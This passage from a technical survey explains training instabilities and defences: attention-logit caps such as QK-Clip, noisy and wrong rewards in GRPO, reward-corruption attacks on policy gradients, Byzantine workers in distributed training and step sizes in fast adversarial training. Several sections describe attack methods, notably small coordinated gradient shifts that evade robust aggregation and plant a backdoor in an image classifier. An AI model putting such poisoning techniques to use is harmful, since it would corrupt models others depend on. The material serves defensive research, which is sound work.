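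One cause of loss spikes is in attention, which a model uses to combine information from different tokens. Each attention head multiplies a token's representation by one set of weights to get a query and by another to get a key. The scaled product of a query and a key is an attention logit, which determines how much one token draws on another. In *Kimi K2*, Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025) at Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, found that these logits soon exceeded 1,000 in a test model with 53 billion weights. They report that logits this large usually lead to loss spikes and sometimes to divergence.

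The test model used the Muon optimizer, which makes each update matrix equally strong in every direction. The size of an update therefore does not depend on the length of the gradient, and one extreme gradient cannot cause a huge step, but the logits still grew. Bai and colleagues suggest that Muon's updates are more likely than Adam's to line up with the directions in which the weights are already strong, and so keep strengthening those directions. A logit depends on both queries and keys, so doubling both sets of weights quadruples it. In this explanation, the danger comes from steady growth over many permitted updates, not from random noise.

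Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, limits the logits directly. After each update, it checks the largest logit each head produced on the batch and, if this is above 100, scales down the head's query and key weights. If a head's largest logit is 400, QK-Clip halves both sets of weights, which brings the logit back to 100. The limit applies to the model's current state, so it needs no anchor and stops slow growth as well as sudden jumps.

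Moonshot then trained *Kimi K2*, a model with about a trillion weights, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The cap acted on 12.7% of the heads at least once in the first 70,000 steps and on none after that. Moonshot did not train a second model of this size without the cap, but it compared two small models, one with a stricter cap of 30, and found almost no difference in loss. This comparison shows that the cap does little harm, but not that it prevents collapse.

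*An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) compares two training runs of a small language model, one with a related cap and one without. The runs used the same data, optimizer and step sizes, and differed only in the cap. Without it, the loss began to rise after 80,000 steps, the run crashed at 104,000, and the loss reached 5.18 by 120,000. With it, the loss stayed between 3.0 and 3.1. This is one pair of runs, but the difference is large.

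Where a cap acts also matters. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) compares emergency measures in low-precision training, applying each at the same step of the same failing runs. Clipping the queries and keys rescued both runs, with final losses of 3.67 and 3.70. Adjusting only the later calculation that turns logits into attention weights rescued neither, with losses of 6.45 and 8.07. A cap on the logits themselves worked only if it also reduced the gradients flowing back to the queries and keys. Keeping a large value from reaching the rest of the network did not by itself stop it from growing.

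A cap on one quantity can also miss growth in another. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a model for predicting data in tables, normalized the queries and keys, which helped stabilize training. But other learned factors that multiply the logits kept growing while the loss stayed almost flat, and the gradient norm rose only later.

Such limits are now common in large runs. *Motif 3* (2026) reuses QK-Clip, and *Musec* (2026) clips the singular values of Muon's momentum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) limits certain internal signals to between −10 and 10, and returns to an earlier state after a loss spike. *InfiX-V1* (2026) added a similar limit only after spikes had appeared. The loss rose briefly, then fell below that of the run without the limit.

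### Random rewards and wrong rewards

Noise can also enter through the reward. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme case by training language models on mathematics problems with rewards decided by a coin flip. The experiments used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which computes advantages by comparing answers to the same prompt and normally applies PPO's ratio clipping to each token. With random rewards, every answer has an expected advantage of zero, so the updates have no consistent direction.

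The experiments compared training with a clip width of 0.2 to training with no clip. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, the clip affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose and the policy's entropy increased in the unclipped runs, while accuracy sometimes fell and entropy decreased in the clipped runs.

An 8-billion-weight version of Llama, trained to imitate a reasoning model, needed the clip more. Without it, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in the first 100 steps, but around step 150 the gradients exploded and accuracy dropped sharply. With the clip, the model made similar gains.

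Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models benefit more from random rewards because most of their answers are already right, so the rewards misdirect them less. This explains why the damage is smaller but does not fully explain why accuracy rises when the expected advantage is zero.

An unclipped objective can also fail when rewards are not random. In *Scientist World* (2026), a language model learned from a fixed set of scored research ideas. One training version weighted each token's loss by its advantage and collapsed because it kept pushing the probabilities of tokens with negative advantages toward zero. Training with a clipped objective stayed stable.

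Wrong labels are harder to deal with than coin-flip rewards because they reward the same mistake every time. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) reexamined earlier claims that language models learn almost as well from wrong labels as from right ones. They found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong labels in the earlier data were correct. After they removed those, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong labels gave accuracy 8.5% to 10% lower than training on clean data.

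They also compared standard GRPO with five modified algorithms on data with half the labels wrong. One let ratios rise to 1.28 but fall only to 0.8, and another adapted its clipping during training. None was consistently better than standard GRPO, and all scored 3.1% to 7.3% below GRPO trained on clean data. Some of the algorithms changed more than the clip, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bound, but nothing in the results suggests that a better clip can make up for wrong labels.

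Training on random integers as labels was worse still. Accuracy fell 6.7% to 27.8% below that of the untrained model, despite the clip.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a condition for when noisy rewards are harmful. Let J be the probability that the checker rewards a correct answer minus the probability that it rewards a wrong one. If it rewards 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.5, and training moves in the right direction but more slowly than it would without noise. If it rewards 40% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, J is −0.2, and training makes wrong answers more common until they dominate. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise, the direction of training changed at J = 0, as predicted.

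This helps explain why half-wrong labels did so much damage in Zhu and Kang's experiments. The wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, so on those questions the checker rewards the mistake and rejects the correct answer. J is therefore negative for those questions, even if the checker is right on most others. A tighter clip can slow the move toward the wrong answer but not reverse it.

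## Attackers who corrupt training data or gradients

An attacker can deliberately cause the kind of consistent error that wrong labels cause by accident. In reinforcement learning, the attacker may falsify part of what the algorithm observes. When many machines train one model together, some may send false gradients. Limits on each update or each contribution slow such attackers, but the defenses that worked also removed false data or detected a bias by tracking it over many rounds.

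### A corrupted share of episodes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, define an attacker who knows the task and the training algorithm and sees everything that has happened so far. After each action, the attacker sees the true reward and next state and can change either to any value. The only limit is that the attacker can corrupt at most a fraction ε of episodes. At ε = 0.01, that is 100 episodes in a run of 10,000, and the attacker can choose which ones as they unfold.

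Earlier theory mostly covered weaker attackers. Some could change only rewards, and others could corrupt only a share of episodes that became negligible as training went on. A constant share is harder to defend against, because collecting more data also gives the attacker more episodes to corrupt.

### A loss that no algorithm can avoid

Zhang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is a task on which its final policy falls short of the best one by at least ε/(2(1 − γ)) with probability at least 1/4, where γ is the discount factor. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this shortfall is at least 0.5, compared with a largest possible total reward of 100.

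The proof uses two nearly identical tasks. Each has a single decision, which leads either to a good situation with a reward of 1 at every step or to a bad one with no reward. Action A reaches the good situation half the time in both tasks. With ε = 0.01, action B reaches it 49.5% of the time in one task and 50.5% in the other. A is the better choice in the first task and B in the second, and the wrong choice lowers the expected return by half a percentage point of 100, or 0.5.

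To make the first task look exactly like the second, the attacker only has to turn a bad outcome of B into a good one in 1% of episodes. The attacker's budget is large enough for this with probability at least 1/2. When it is, the two tasks produce the same data, so any algorithm must choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them. Multiplying the two probabilities gives at least a 1/4 chance of a wrong choice.

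Nothing in this argument depends on how the algorithm updates its policy, so a smaller trust region or step size cannot reduce the loss.

The unavoidable loss can be larger when honest rewards vary more. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) considers an algorithm that learns the value of each action while an attacker corrupts each reward with probability ε. Ignoring constants, its lower bound is √ε/(1 − γ), which is about 10 for the same ε and γ. A square root typically arises when honest rewards can be rare and large. For example, a reward of 10 that occurs once in 100 steps has a variance of about 1 and adds 0.1 to the average. An attacker who controls 1% of the data can fake or erase such a reward, which shifts the average by √ε = 0.1 instead of 0.01.

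### Why the natural policy gradient resists small false rewards

The natural policy gradient, the method behind TRPO, tolerates some corruption without special defenses. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the false rewards stay between 0 and 1, the loss grows at most in proportion to √ε. They assume that an action's expected future reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that training can start from a wide spread of situations.

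Each update first fits the weights w of that sum to the observed rewards by least squares, with a cap W on the length of w. It then adds ηw to the policy's weights, where η is the step size. The proof combines three observations:

1. The rewards, the features and w are all bounded, so each false episode can distort the fit only by a limited amount. A share ε of false episodes adds an error proportional to ε to the mean squared error of the fit.
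2. With an exact fit, the average gap to the best policy would shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T updates. An inexact fit adds a term proportional to the square root of the mean squared error, and therefore to √ε.
3. The attacker may concentrate the false episodes in a few updates or spread them out. Because a square root rises fastest near zero, spreading them evenly does the most harm, and the total is then still proportional to √ε.

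The theorem uses short steps. With four actions and 1,000 updates, each update can move the policy's weights by at most 0.053. But the step size affects only the term that shrinks with more updates. The √ε term stays small because the rewards and the fit are bounded, and shorter steps would not reduce it.

The theorem shows how the loss grows with ε, but its bound is too loose to predict the loss. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is W√(aκε/(1 − γ)³), where a is the number of actions and κ measures how well the starting situations cover those that the best policy visits. With two actions, W = 1, κ = 1 (its best value), ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 141. This is more than the largest possible total reward, and W would normally be much larger than 1.

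### Filtered Policy Gradient

An attacker who can report rewards of any size can distort an ordinary least-squares fit with very few episodes. The Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG) algorithm that Zhang and colleagues propose therefore replaces the fit with SEVER, an existing method for removing outliers:

1. Fit the weights to the data that remain.
2. For each data point, compute the gradient of its squared error, which measures how strongly the point pulls on the fit and in which direction.
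3. Find the direction in which these pulls vary most, and score each point by the square of its deviation in that direction.
4. If the average score is below a threshold, stop. Otherwise, draw a random cutoff between zero and the largest score, remove the points above it, and start again.

A small share of points can shift the average a long way only if they lie far from it. If 1% of the points shift the average by 1, they must deviate by about 100, which gives them scores of about 10,000 and raises the average score by about 100. Whenever the average score exceeds the threshold, the false points account for at least half of the total score, so each removal eliminates, on average, at least as many false points as true ones.

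False points close to the others pass the filter, but they can do only limited damage. The mean squared error of the fit grows with √ε, and the policy's loss grows with the square root of that error, ε^(1/4).

| Result | Loss grows with | Value at ε = 0.01 | Reduction in ε that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any algorithm | ε | 0.01 | 2 times |
| Natural policy gradient, false rewards between 0 and 1 | √ε | 0.10 | 4 times |
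| FPG, false rewards of any size | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 16 times |

Zhang and colleagues leave open how far a better algorithm could narrow the gap between the lower bound and the guarantees. They also analyze a version that explores by itself, without relying on a wide spread of starting situations. Its guarantee is much weaker, with a bound that grows with d²ε^(1/7), where d is the number of features.

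Robust gradient estimates protect better against large corruptions than against a large share of corrupted data. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this in a grid world whose rewards change in response to the policy. Repeated retraining with an ordinary gradient estimate oscillated, and larger corruptions caused larger swings. With a robust estimate, the size of the corruption made almost no difference. Both versions got worse as the share of corrupted data grew.

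### The test on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues built FPG into TRPO and compared it with ordinary TRPO on six simulated robot tasks, with three runs each. The attacker corrupted 1% of the episodes by reversing the sign of every reward and multiplying it by a constant that set the attack's strength. The researchers tried strengths from 1 to 64 and reported results for the one that harmed each algorithm most.

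At an attack strength of 64, TRPO failed on all six tasks, while FPG performed about as well as TRPO did without an attack. On Humanoid, the hardest task, TRPO withstood strengths of 1, 2 and 4, which fits the theorem for small false rewards. FPG withstood every strength, and its filter caught a larger share of the false data as the attack grew stronger. In a separate run at a strength of 100, the half-cheetah robot learned to run backward with TRPO but still learned to run forward with FPG.

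Both algorithms limited the KL divergence from the previous policy to 0.01 nats at each update, so every update that led TRPO to a useless or reversed policy was within the limit. The algorithm with the filter did better because the filter changed the direction of the updates.

This attack was much weaker than the one in the theory, because it changed only rewards and did not try to evade the filter. Unlike the theoretical version of FPG, the practical version needs the user to supply an upper limit on ε, because by default it removes a fraction 2ε of the data.

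Broader tests have been less encouraging. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 60 tasks in which rewards, observations, actions or the environment can be disturbed. On difficult tasks, existing algorithms, including those designed to be robust, often performed poorly even when only one of these was disturbed.

### Why a strength of 64 was enough

Simple averaging does not explain why TRPO failed at an attack strength of 64. If honest episodes contribute a signal of 1 and the attack has strength k, the average signal is 0.99 − 0.01k, which is negative only when k is above 99. This fits the backward running at 100, but at 64 the average is still 0.35, which points in the right direction.

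The appendix to Zhang and colleagues' work gives details of the algorithm that suggest an explanation, although they did not test it:

- **Small batches.** Each update used 25,000 simulated steps. A half-cheetah episode normally lasts 1,000 steps, so a batch holds about 25 episodes. If the corrupted episodes fall at random, about 22% of batches contain at least one. With exactly one at a strength of 64, the average signal is (24 − 64)/25 = −1.6, so the update points the wrong way. In such a batch, any strength above 24 is enough.
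- **Steps of similar length.** Because TRPO scales each update to its KL limit, an update from a corrupted batch can move the policy as far as one from a clean batch.
- **False data in the checks.** TRPO uses a value network to estimate advantages, and this network also learned from the false rewards. Its errors can carry over into later batches, including clean ones. The line search evaluated each update on the same corrupted batch, so it could approve an update in the wrong direction. FPG used the filtered data for both.

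Small batches and equal steps probably explain only part of the damage. Nearly four in five batches would still be clean, so correct updates would outnumber reversed ones. The value network is a likely source of the rest, because it can spread the effect of one corrupted episode over many updates.

### Recovery from a limited attack

A small step size can guarantee recovery if the total amount of corruption is limited. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Wang and Fang, 2025) studies repeated choices among K actions in a fixed setting. The attacker can alter the actions' expected rewards by a total of at most C over the whole run.

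The SAMBA algorithm makes small changes to the action probabilities. When an action other than the most probable one yields a reward of 1, SAMBA multiplies that action's probability by 1 + α. With α = 0.1, a false reward can raise a probability of 0.20 only to 0.22. The next policy depends only on the current policy and the latest choice and reward, so each false reward is used in only one update. Liu and colleagues show that SAMBA recovers from corruption in a number of rounds roughly proportional to the amount of corruption.

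Let r be the best action's expected reward and Δ the gap between r and the next best action's expected reward. The total loss over T rounds is then at most of order (K log T + C)/Δ. This bound requires α to be below Δ/(r − Δ). For r = 0.6 and Δ = 0.1, α must be below 0.2.

The guarantee is much weaker against an attacker who controls a constant share of the rounds. The algorithm still recovers from each false reward, but new ones keep arriving. C therefore grows in proportion to T, and the average loss per round stays on the order of ε/Δ however long training lasts.

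### Training shared among many machines

In distributed training, a server sends the current model to many machines, called workers. Each worker computes an update from its own data, and the server combines the updates. Plain averaging is unsafe because a single worker can send an update large enough to move the average anywhere. Researchers call workers that send arbitrary updates Byzantine, whether the workers are hostile or faulty.

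Many defenses limit the influence of extreme messages. The median takes the middle value for each weight, and the trimmed mean drops outlying values and averages the rest. Krum selects the message closest to its neighbors, and Bulyan combines Krum with a trimmed mean.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that these defenses fail against small, consistent shifts. Honest messages differ because workers use different samples of data. If the hostile workers all send the same value within this normal spread, no single message looks suspicious.

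On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. In the attack, about 20% of the 51 workers were hostile and shifted every weight by one standard deviation of the honest values. Plain averaging then lost 28% of the attack-free accuracy, the trimmed mean 45%, Bulyan 52% and Krum 66%.

Averaging did best because it diluted the shift. In a similar test on handwritten digits, 24% of the workers shifted their values by 1.5 standard deviations, which moved the average by 0.24 × 1.5 = 0.36 standard deviations. Krum uses one worker's message in full, so when it selects a hostile worker's message, the whole shift goes into the model. Averaging is still not a usable defense because it doesn't protect against large false messages.

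The damage does not always show up in accuracy. Baruch and colleagues used shifts of at most 0.2 standard deviations to plant a backdoor, a pattern that makes the model give a label the attacker chose. On CIFAR-10, the pattern still worked on 81% to 95% of test images under the three defenses, while accuracy on ordinary images was 52% to 56%.

### How a small bias adds up

A model with a single weight x shows why limits on individual steps do not solve this. Let the loss be ½μx² with a curvature μ of 0.01, so the minimum is at zero. Honest gradients have random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and hostile workers shift the average gradient by 0.36, as in the digit test. Training comes to rest where the slope cancels the shift. That happens when 0.01x = 0.36, so x = 36. Starting from zero, the average position is:

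| Rounds | Step size 0.1 | Step size 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 23 |
| 100,000 | 36 | 36 |

Making the step size ten times smaller delays the damage tenfold, but the weight ends up in the same place. A smaller step size does reduce the effect of random noise. With 38 honest workers out of 50, noise scatters x by about 0.3 around its resting point at a step size of 0.1, and by only about 0.1 at 0.01.

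Capping each worker's message does not help here either. With a very small cap, almost every message reaches the cap, so each one counts only as a vote to move up or down. The hostile 24% all vote the same way. The honest workers balance them only when about 66% of the honest votes are to return to the minimum and 34% are to move away. If the noise follows a bell curve, this happens when x is about 41. The cap weakens honest and false messages alike, and the model ends up slightly further from the minimum than with no cap.

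### Why the server needs a memory

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that if a share ε of the workers is hostile, any aggregation rule that ignores which worker sent which message in earlier rounds can leave an error of order εσ²/μ. Here σ² is the variance of the honest workers' gradients and μ is the curvature of the loss. More rounds do not remove this error, and it grows as the loss becomes flatter.

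As in the lower bound for corrupted episodes, the proof builds two problems that produce the same data. An example with 600 workers and a curvature of 1 shows how:

- In one problem, every worker is honest. A worker's gradient is usually x, but once in a hundred times it is x − 10. The average gradient is x − 0.1, so the minimum is at 0.1.
- In the other problem, honest workers always send x, so the minimum is at 0. But 36 workers are hostile, and in each round about six of them send x − 10.

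Either way, the server receives about 594 messages of x and six of x − 10. If it does not track who sent them, it cannot tell whether the minimum is at 0.1 or at 0.

The two problems are easy to tell apart if you record who sends the unusual messages. Over 1,000 rounds, each worker in the honest problem sends about ten of them. In the other problem, the 36 hostile workers send about 167 each and the other workers send none.

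This only works if the attacker controls the same workers throughout. If the attacker could control a different set in every round, the lower bound would apply to every method. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, so that an attacker cannot keep returning under new identities.

### Centered clipping and momentum

In Karimireddy and colleagues' method, each worker keeps a running average of its gradients, called momentum, and sends it to the server, so the server does not need to keep a full record. At each round, the new momentum is β times the old momentum plus (1 − β) times the latest gradient. With β = 0.99, the average covers roughly the last 100 gradients.

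This averaging reduces the standard deviation of honest noise about tenfold, because the noise changes from round to round, but it leaves a constant bias the same size. In the one-weight example, a shift of 1.5 was well within the normal spread of gradients, but it is 15 standard deviations away from honest momentum. To stay as well hidden, the attackers would have to reduce their shift to 0.15. With plain averaging, the weight would then settle at 3.6 instead of 36.

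The server combines the messages by centered clipping. It measures how each worker's message differs from v, the combined value from the previous round. The anchor v is therefore an earlier gradient estimate, not an earlier model. The server shortens any difference longer than a limit τ, then adds the average of the differences to v, so one worker can move the result by at most τ divided by the number of workers. Suppose v = 1.0 and τ = 0.5, and five workers send 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 50, where the last is an attacker. The differences become 0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0.5, so the new value is 1.14. The average of the four honest messages is 1.05, while the average of all five is 10.84.

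Centered clipping also handles unusual honest data better than the median does. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier without any attackers, on data in which each class was half as common as the one before. The median rules and Krum treated gradients from the rare classes as outliers. Models trained with these rules learned only the two most common classes and reached 75% accuracy, while centered clipping was unaffected.

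Their main tests used CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them hostile. Under Baruch and colleagues' attack, every robust rule, including centered clipping, lost considerable accuracy without momentum. With momentum, which carries over information from earlier gradients, centered clipping came close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

In theory, momentum with a suitable robust rule removes the permanent error. With n workers, a fraction ε of them hostile, the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to √(σ²(1/n + ε)/T) over T rounds. If 10 of 100 workers are hostile, 1/n + ε rises from 0.01 to 0.11, so reaching the same accuracy takes about 11 times as many rounds, ignoring constants. But the bound for centered clipping includes a constant factor of 4,000 and covers at most 10% hostile workers, so it doesn't guarantee the good results in the experiments, which used 20% and,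 for one attack, 44%.

The model must move slowly because an average of old gradients is useful only if the slope has not changed much since the workers computed them. The proof sets 1 − β to 8Lη, where L is the largest curvature and η the step size, so averaging over a longer history requires a smaller step. In the one-weight example, L is 0.01, so β = 0.99 corresponds to a step size of 0.125. Short steps keep the average accurate enough to expose the attackers, but do not stop them on their own.

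### When honest workers have different data

These results assume that all honest workers draw on the same kind of data. In federated learning, where phones or hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records, the data differ. Suppose nine workers have losses with a minimum at 0 and a tenth has a loss with a minimum at 10, all with the same curvature. The best shared value is 1 if the tenth worker is honest and 0 if it is hostile. Remembering past gradients does not help distinguish the two cases, because an honest worker with unusual data sends unusual gradients in every round, just as an attacker would.

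Recent methods are guaranteed to reduce error only to a floor that depends on how much the honest workers differ. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) applies momentum twice and compresses the messages. Its method converges to such a floor when fewer than half the workers are hostile, at a rate comparable to ordinary training with momentum.

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) combines robust aggregation with a trust region. The server uses a robust rule to combine the workers' momentum, then takes the best step within a fixed distance of the current model. Hostile workers cannot lengthen this step, but they can still change its direction, so the error floor remains.

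Malinovsky and colleagues also point out that the theory of centered clipping requires a limit τ based on how widely the honest messages vary, which the server may not know. This may matter less in practice, since Karimireddy and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed little across limits of 0.1, 10 and 1,000.

In tests on image classifiers and a small language model, the Muon version did better under attack than both ordinary gradient descent and a version with normalized steps. Normalized steps also have a fixed length, so a limit on length alone does not explain Muon's advantage. In a separate comparison under one attack of limited size, a robust rule based on the geometric median did substantially better than plain averaging.

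Another approach keeps participants' contributions separate. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the participants into groups, trains one policy per group, and combines the policies' actions when it is time to act. With six participants in three groups and one attacker, one policy may be useless, but the other two have never used the attacker's data. A small bias can build up throughout training without spreading to the other groups. The drawback is that each policy learns from fewer participants.

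## Step size in fast adversarial training

Adversarial training defends against attackers who alter the inputs of a finished model rather than tamper with its training. Most of the research uses image classifiers, whose predictions can change when every pixel changes by an amount too small for a person to notice. The attacker may change each pixel by at most the perturbation radius ε, often 8/255, or 8 levels on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

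### An attack inside every update

Each update begins with an inner search, within the radius, for the altered image that raises the model's loss the most. An outer step then changes the weights to lower the loss on that image. In this section, "step size" means how much the pixel values of a training image can change in one step of the inner search, not how much the weights change.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) searches in a single step. It computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel and moves every pixel by the step size in the direction that raises the loss. In the plain version, the step size equals ε, so every pixel with a nonzero slope moves to the edge of the permitted range. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps, recomputes the slopes after each one, and clips any change larger than ε.

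FGSM and PGD find similar images as long as the loss rises steadily across the permitted range. But suppose the loss is 0.2 at the original image, 2.5 after a change of 4/255 and 0.1 after a change of 8/255. FGSM goes straight to 8/255, where the loss is so low that training has almost nothing to correct. PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches the peak at 4/255 and stays near it. However, each PGD step needs another pass through the network, so a ten-step search makes training roughly ten times slower than ordinary training.

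### The step size at which training collapses

Researchers had largely dismissed FGSM training as too weak when Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, revived it with one change. They started each attack from a random point within the radius instead of from the original image. They trained on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255 and tested each model with 50-step PGD, averaging three runs:

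| Inner search | Step size | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from a random start | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM from a random start | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD with seven steps | shorter steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Each FGSM run took about 12 minutes, and each PGD run took 69. With a random start, robust accuracy improved as the step size rose to 10/255. At step sizes above 11/255, robust accuracy ended at 0%.

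Wong and colleagues called this failure catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a typical case with plain FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% within a single epoch, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Because training uses only FGSM, the training metrics show a sudden improvement.

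Wong and colleagues' remedy was early stopping. At the end of each epoch, they attacked one batch of training images with five-step PGD and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. This recovered a robust accuracy of 38.9% for plain FGSM and 40.4% for FGSM with a random start and a step size of 16/255. But accuracy on ordinary images was only about 71%, because training had ended so early.

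The check also needs a strong enough attack. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that a collapsed model still scored 86% against three PGD steps of 2/255, but ten-step PGD defeated it.

### Why long steps fail

Wong and colleagues suspected a lack of variety in the training perturbations. Plain FGSM changes nearly every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, so the model may learn to resist only those values. A random start adds values in between, but a step of 2ε removes them because it moves every pixel's perturbation to +ε or −ε regardless of where it started.

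Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by running ten-step PGD and then pushing every pixel to the edge of the allowed range. Training on these images gave 50.6% robust accuracy, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD, so variety is not necessary. They proposed that the random start helps by reducing the total change. With a radius of 8/255 and a step size of 10/255, if the step is upward, a pixel that starts at −6/255 ends at +4/255, while one that starts at +3/255 stops at the limit of +8/255.

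For a step size α of up to 2ε, the root-mean-square change per pixel is √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)). At a radius ε of 8/255, this gives 6.5/255 for a step size of 8/255, 7.1/255 for 10/255, 7.4/255 for 11/255 and the full 8/255 for 16/255. In the table, training collapsed only in the two cases where the change reaches 8/255.

If size is what matters, plain FGSM with a shorter step should do as well as FGSM with a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cut plain FGSM's step size to 7/255 and got 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% for plain FGSM at 8/255. All three figures are averages of five runs with early stopping.

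A shorter step is safer because FGSM relies on the slope at its starting point. If the slope is the same everywhere within the radius, one step finds the worst permitted image exactly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close this is to being true using *gradient alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the slopes at an image and at a random point within the radius. It is 1 when the slopes point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. During the collapse at epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

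In a network with only four filters, they traced this loss of alignment to one filter that had become an edge detector, which greatly amplifies small pixel noise. Its weights had grown much larger than those of the other filters. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible in deep networks.

GradAlign aims to prevent collapse by adding a term to the training loss that penalizes low gradient alignment. With a radius of 16/255 and no early stopping, it reached 28.9% robust accuracy, while FGSM with a random start collapsed to 0% and ten-step PGD reached 33.2%. Two-step PGD averaged 9.9%, with large differences between runs, so a second step does not remove the risk of collapse at large radii. Training with GradAlign takes about three times as long as training with FGSM.

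One of their results does not fit the size explanation. On ImageNet, with a radius of 6/255, the random start collapsed to 0.1% while plain FGSM kept 20.6%. The random start makes smaller changes on average, so it should have been less likely to collapse. They did not repeat this compute-intensive experiment with different random seeds.

### What shorter steps cost

When the radius is 8/255, a step of 7/255 from the original image never changes a pixel by more than 7/255, but an attacker can change it by up to 8/255. The model therefore trains against a smaller set of inputs than it will face. This matters little at a radius of 8/255, but at 16/255 the same step covers less than half the radius.

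The random start doesn't solve this problem. At the step size of 1.25ε that Wong and colleagues recommend, it raised the largest workable radius on CIFAR-10 only from 6/255 to 9/255. At a radius of 16/255, random-start training with early stopping reached 22.2% robust accuracy, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD.

In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) asked whether every image needs the same step-size limit. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by the average length of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels, then trained separate models on images with short and long gradients. None of these models collapsed at a step size of 10/255, but as the step size grew, the models trained on long-gradient images collapsed first.

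The ATAS method takes shorter steps on images with longer gradients. On CIFAR-10, the step size is 16/255 × 0.01/(0.01 + g), where g is a running estimate of the image's gradient length. The step is almost 16/255 when g is near zero, 8/255 when g = 0.01, and 4/255 when g = 0.03. Each attack starts from the altered image from the previous epoch, so even short steps can reach the edge of the allowed range of changes over several epochs.

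Huang and colleagues compared ATAS with other methods on a large network, WideResNet-28-10, measuring accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. FGSM with a random start collapsed to 0%. ATAS reached 48.7% after 1.6 hours of training, and ten-step PGD reached 51.3% after 8.5 hours. ATTA, which also reuses earlier altered images but has a fixed step size, reached 46.8%. In this comparison, the adaptive step added about two points but was not needed to prevent collapse.

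Huang and colleagues isolated the adaptive step better in a separate test, where they added it to FGSM with a random start on the same network. Training no longer collapsed, even though the average step size was 10.8/255, larger than the fixed 8/255 that had failed. How the steps were distributed among images therefore mattered more than their average size.

They also prove that adaptive steps speed up convergence. The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the weights and concave in the pixels, which is not true of neural networks.

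### Steps that respond to curvature

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the step size during training. It compares the slopes of the loss at the start and end of each attack step, which training already computes. If the slopes are similar, the loss is nearly linear and a long step is safe.

Let v be a running measure of this agreement, equal to 1 when the slopes are identical. The largest step for the next batch is 0.02/(1 − v), capped at 16/255 when the radius is 8/255. This limit is about 5/255 at v = 0 and 10/255 at v = 0.5, and it reaches the cap at about v = 0.68. Each pixel's color values then move by separate random amounts between zero and the limit.

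A related measure, the cosine between the two slopes, starts to fall shortly before collapse. In one FGSM run, the fall began about 50 batches before the accuracies against FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

The clearest results come from PathMNIST, a set of medical images on which many fast methods fail. With a radius of 8/255, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Two earlier fast methods, N-FGSM and AAER, reached 1.9% each, and plain FGSM reached 0.4%. Removing SORA's rule for choosing the step size lowered its accuracy on PathMNIST against ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Teymourian and colleagues used the same settings for SORA throughout, but their search found no settings for the earlier methods that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10, so a step size that is safe on one dataset can be unsafe on another.

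On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step size for almost the whole run. It does not clip the combined change to the radius, so the root-mean-square change per pixel at that step size is about 10/255. Plain FGSM collapses at a smaller change, so the size of the change alone does not determine whether training fails.

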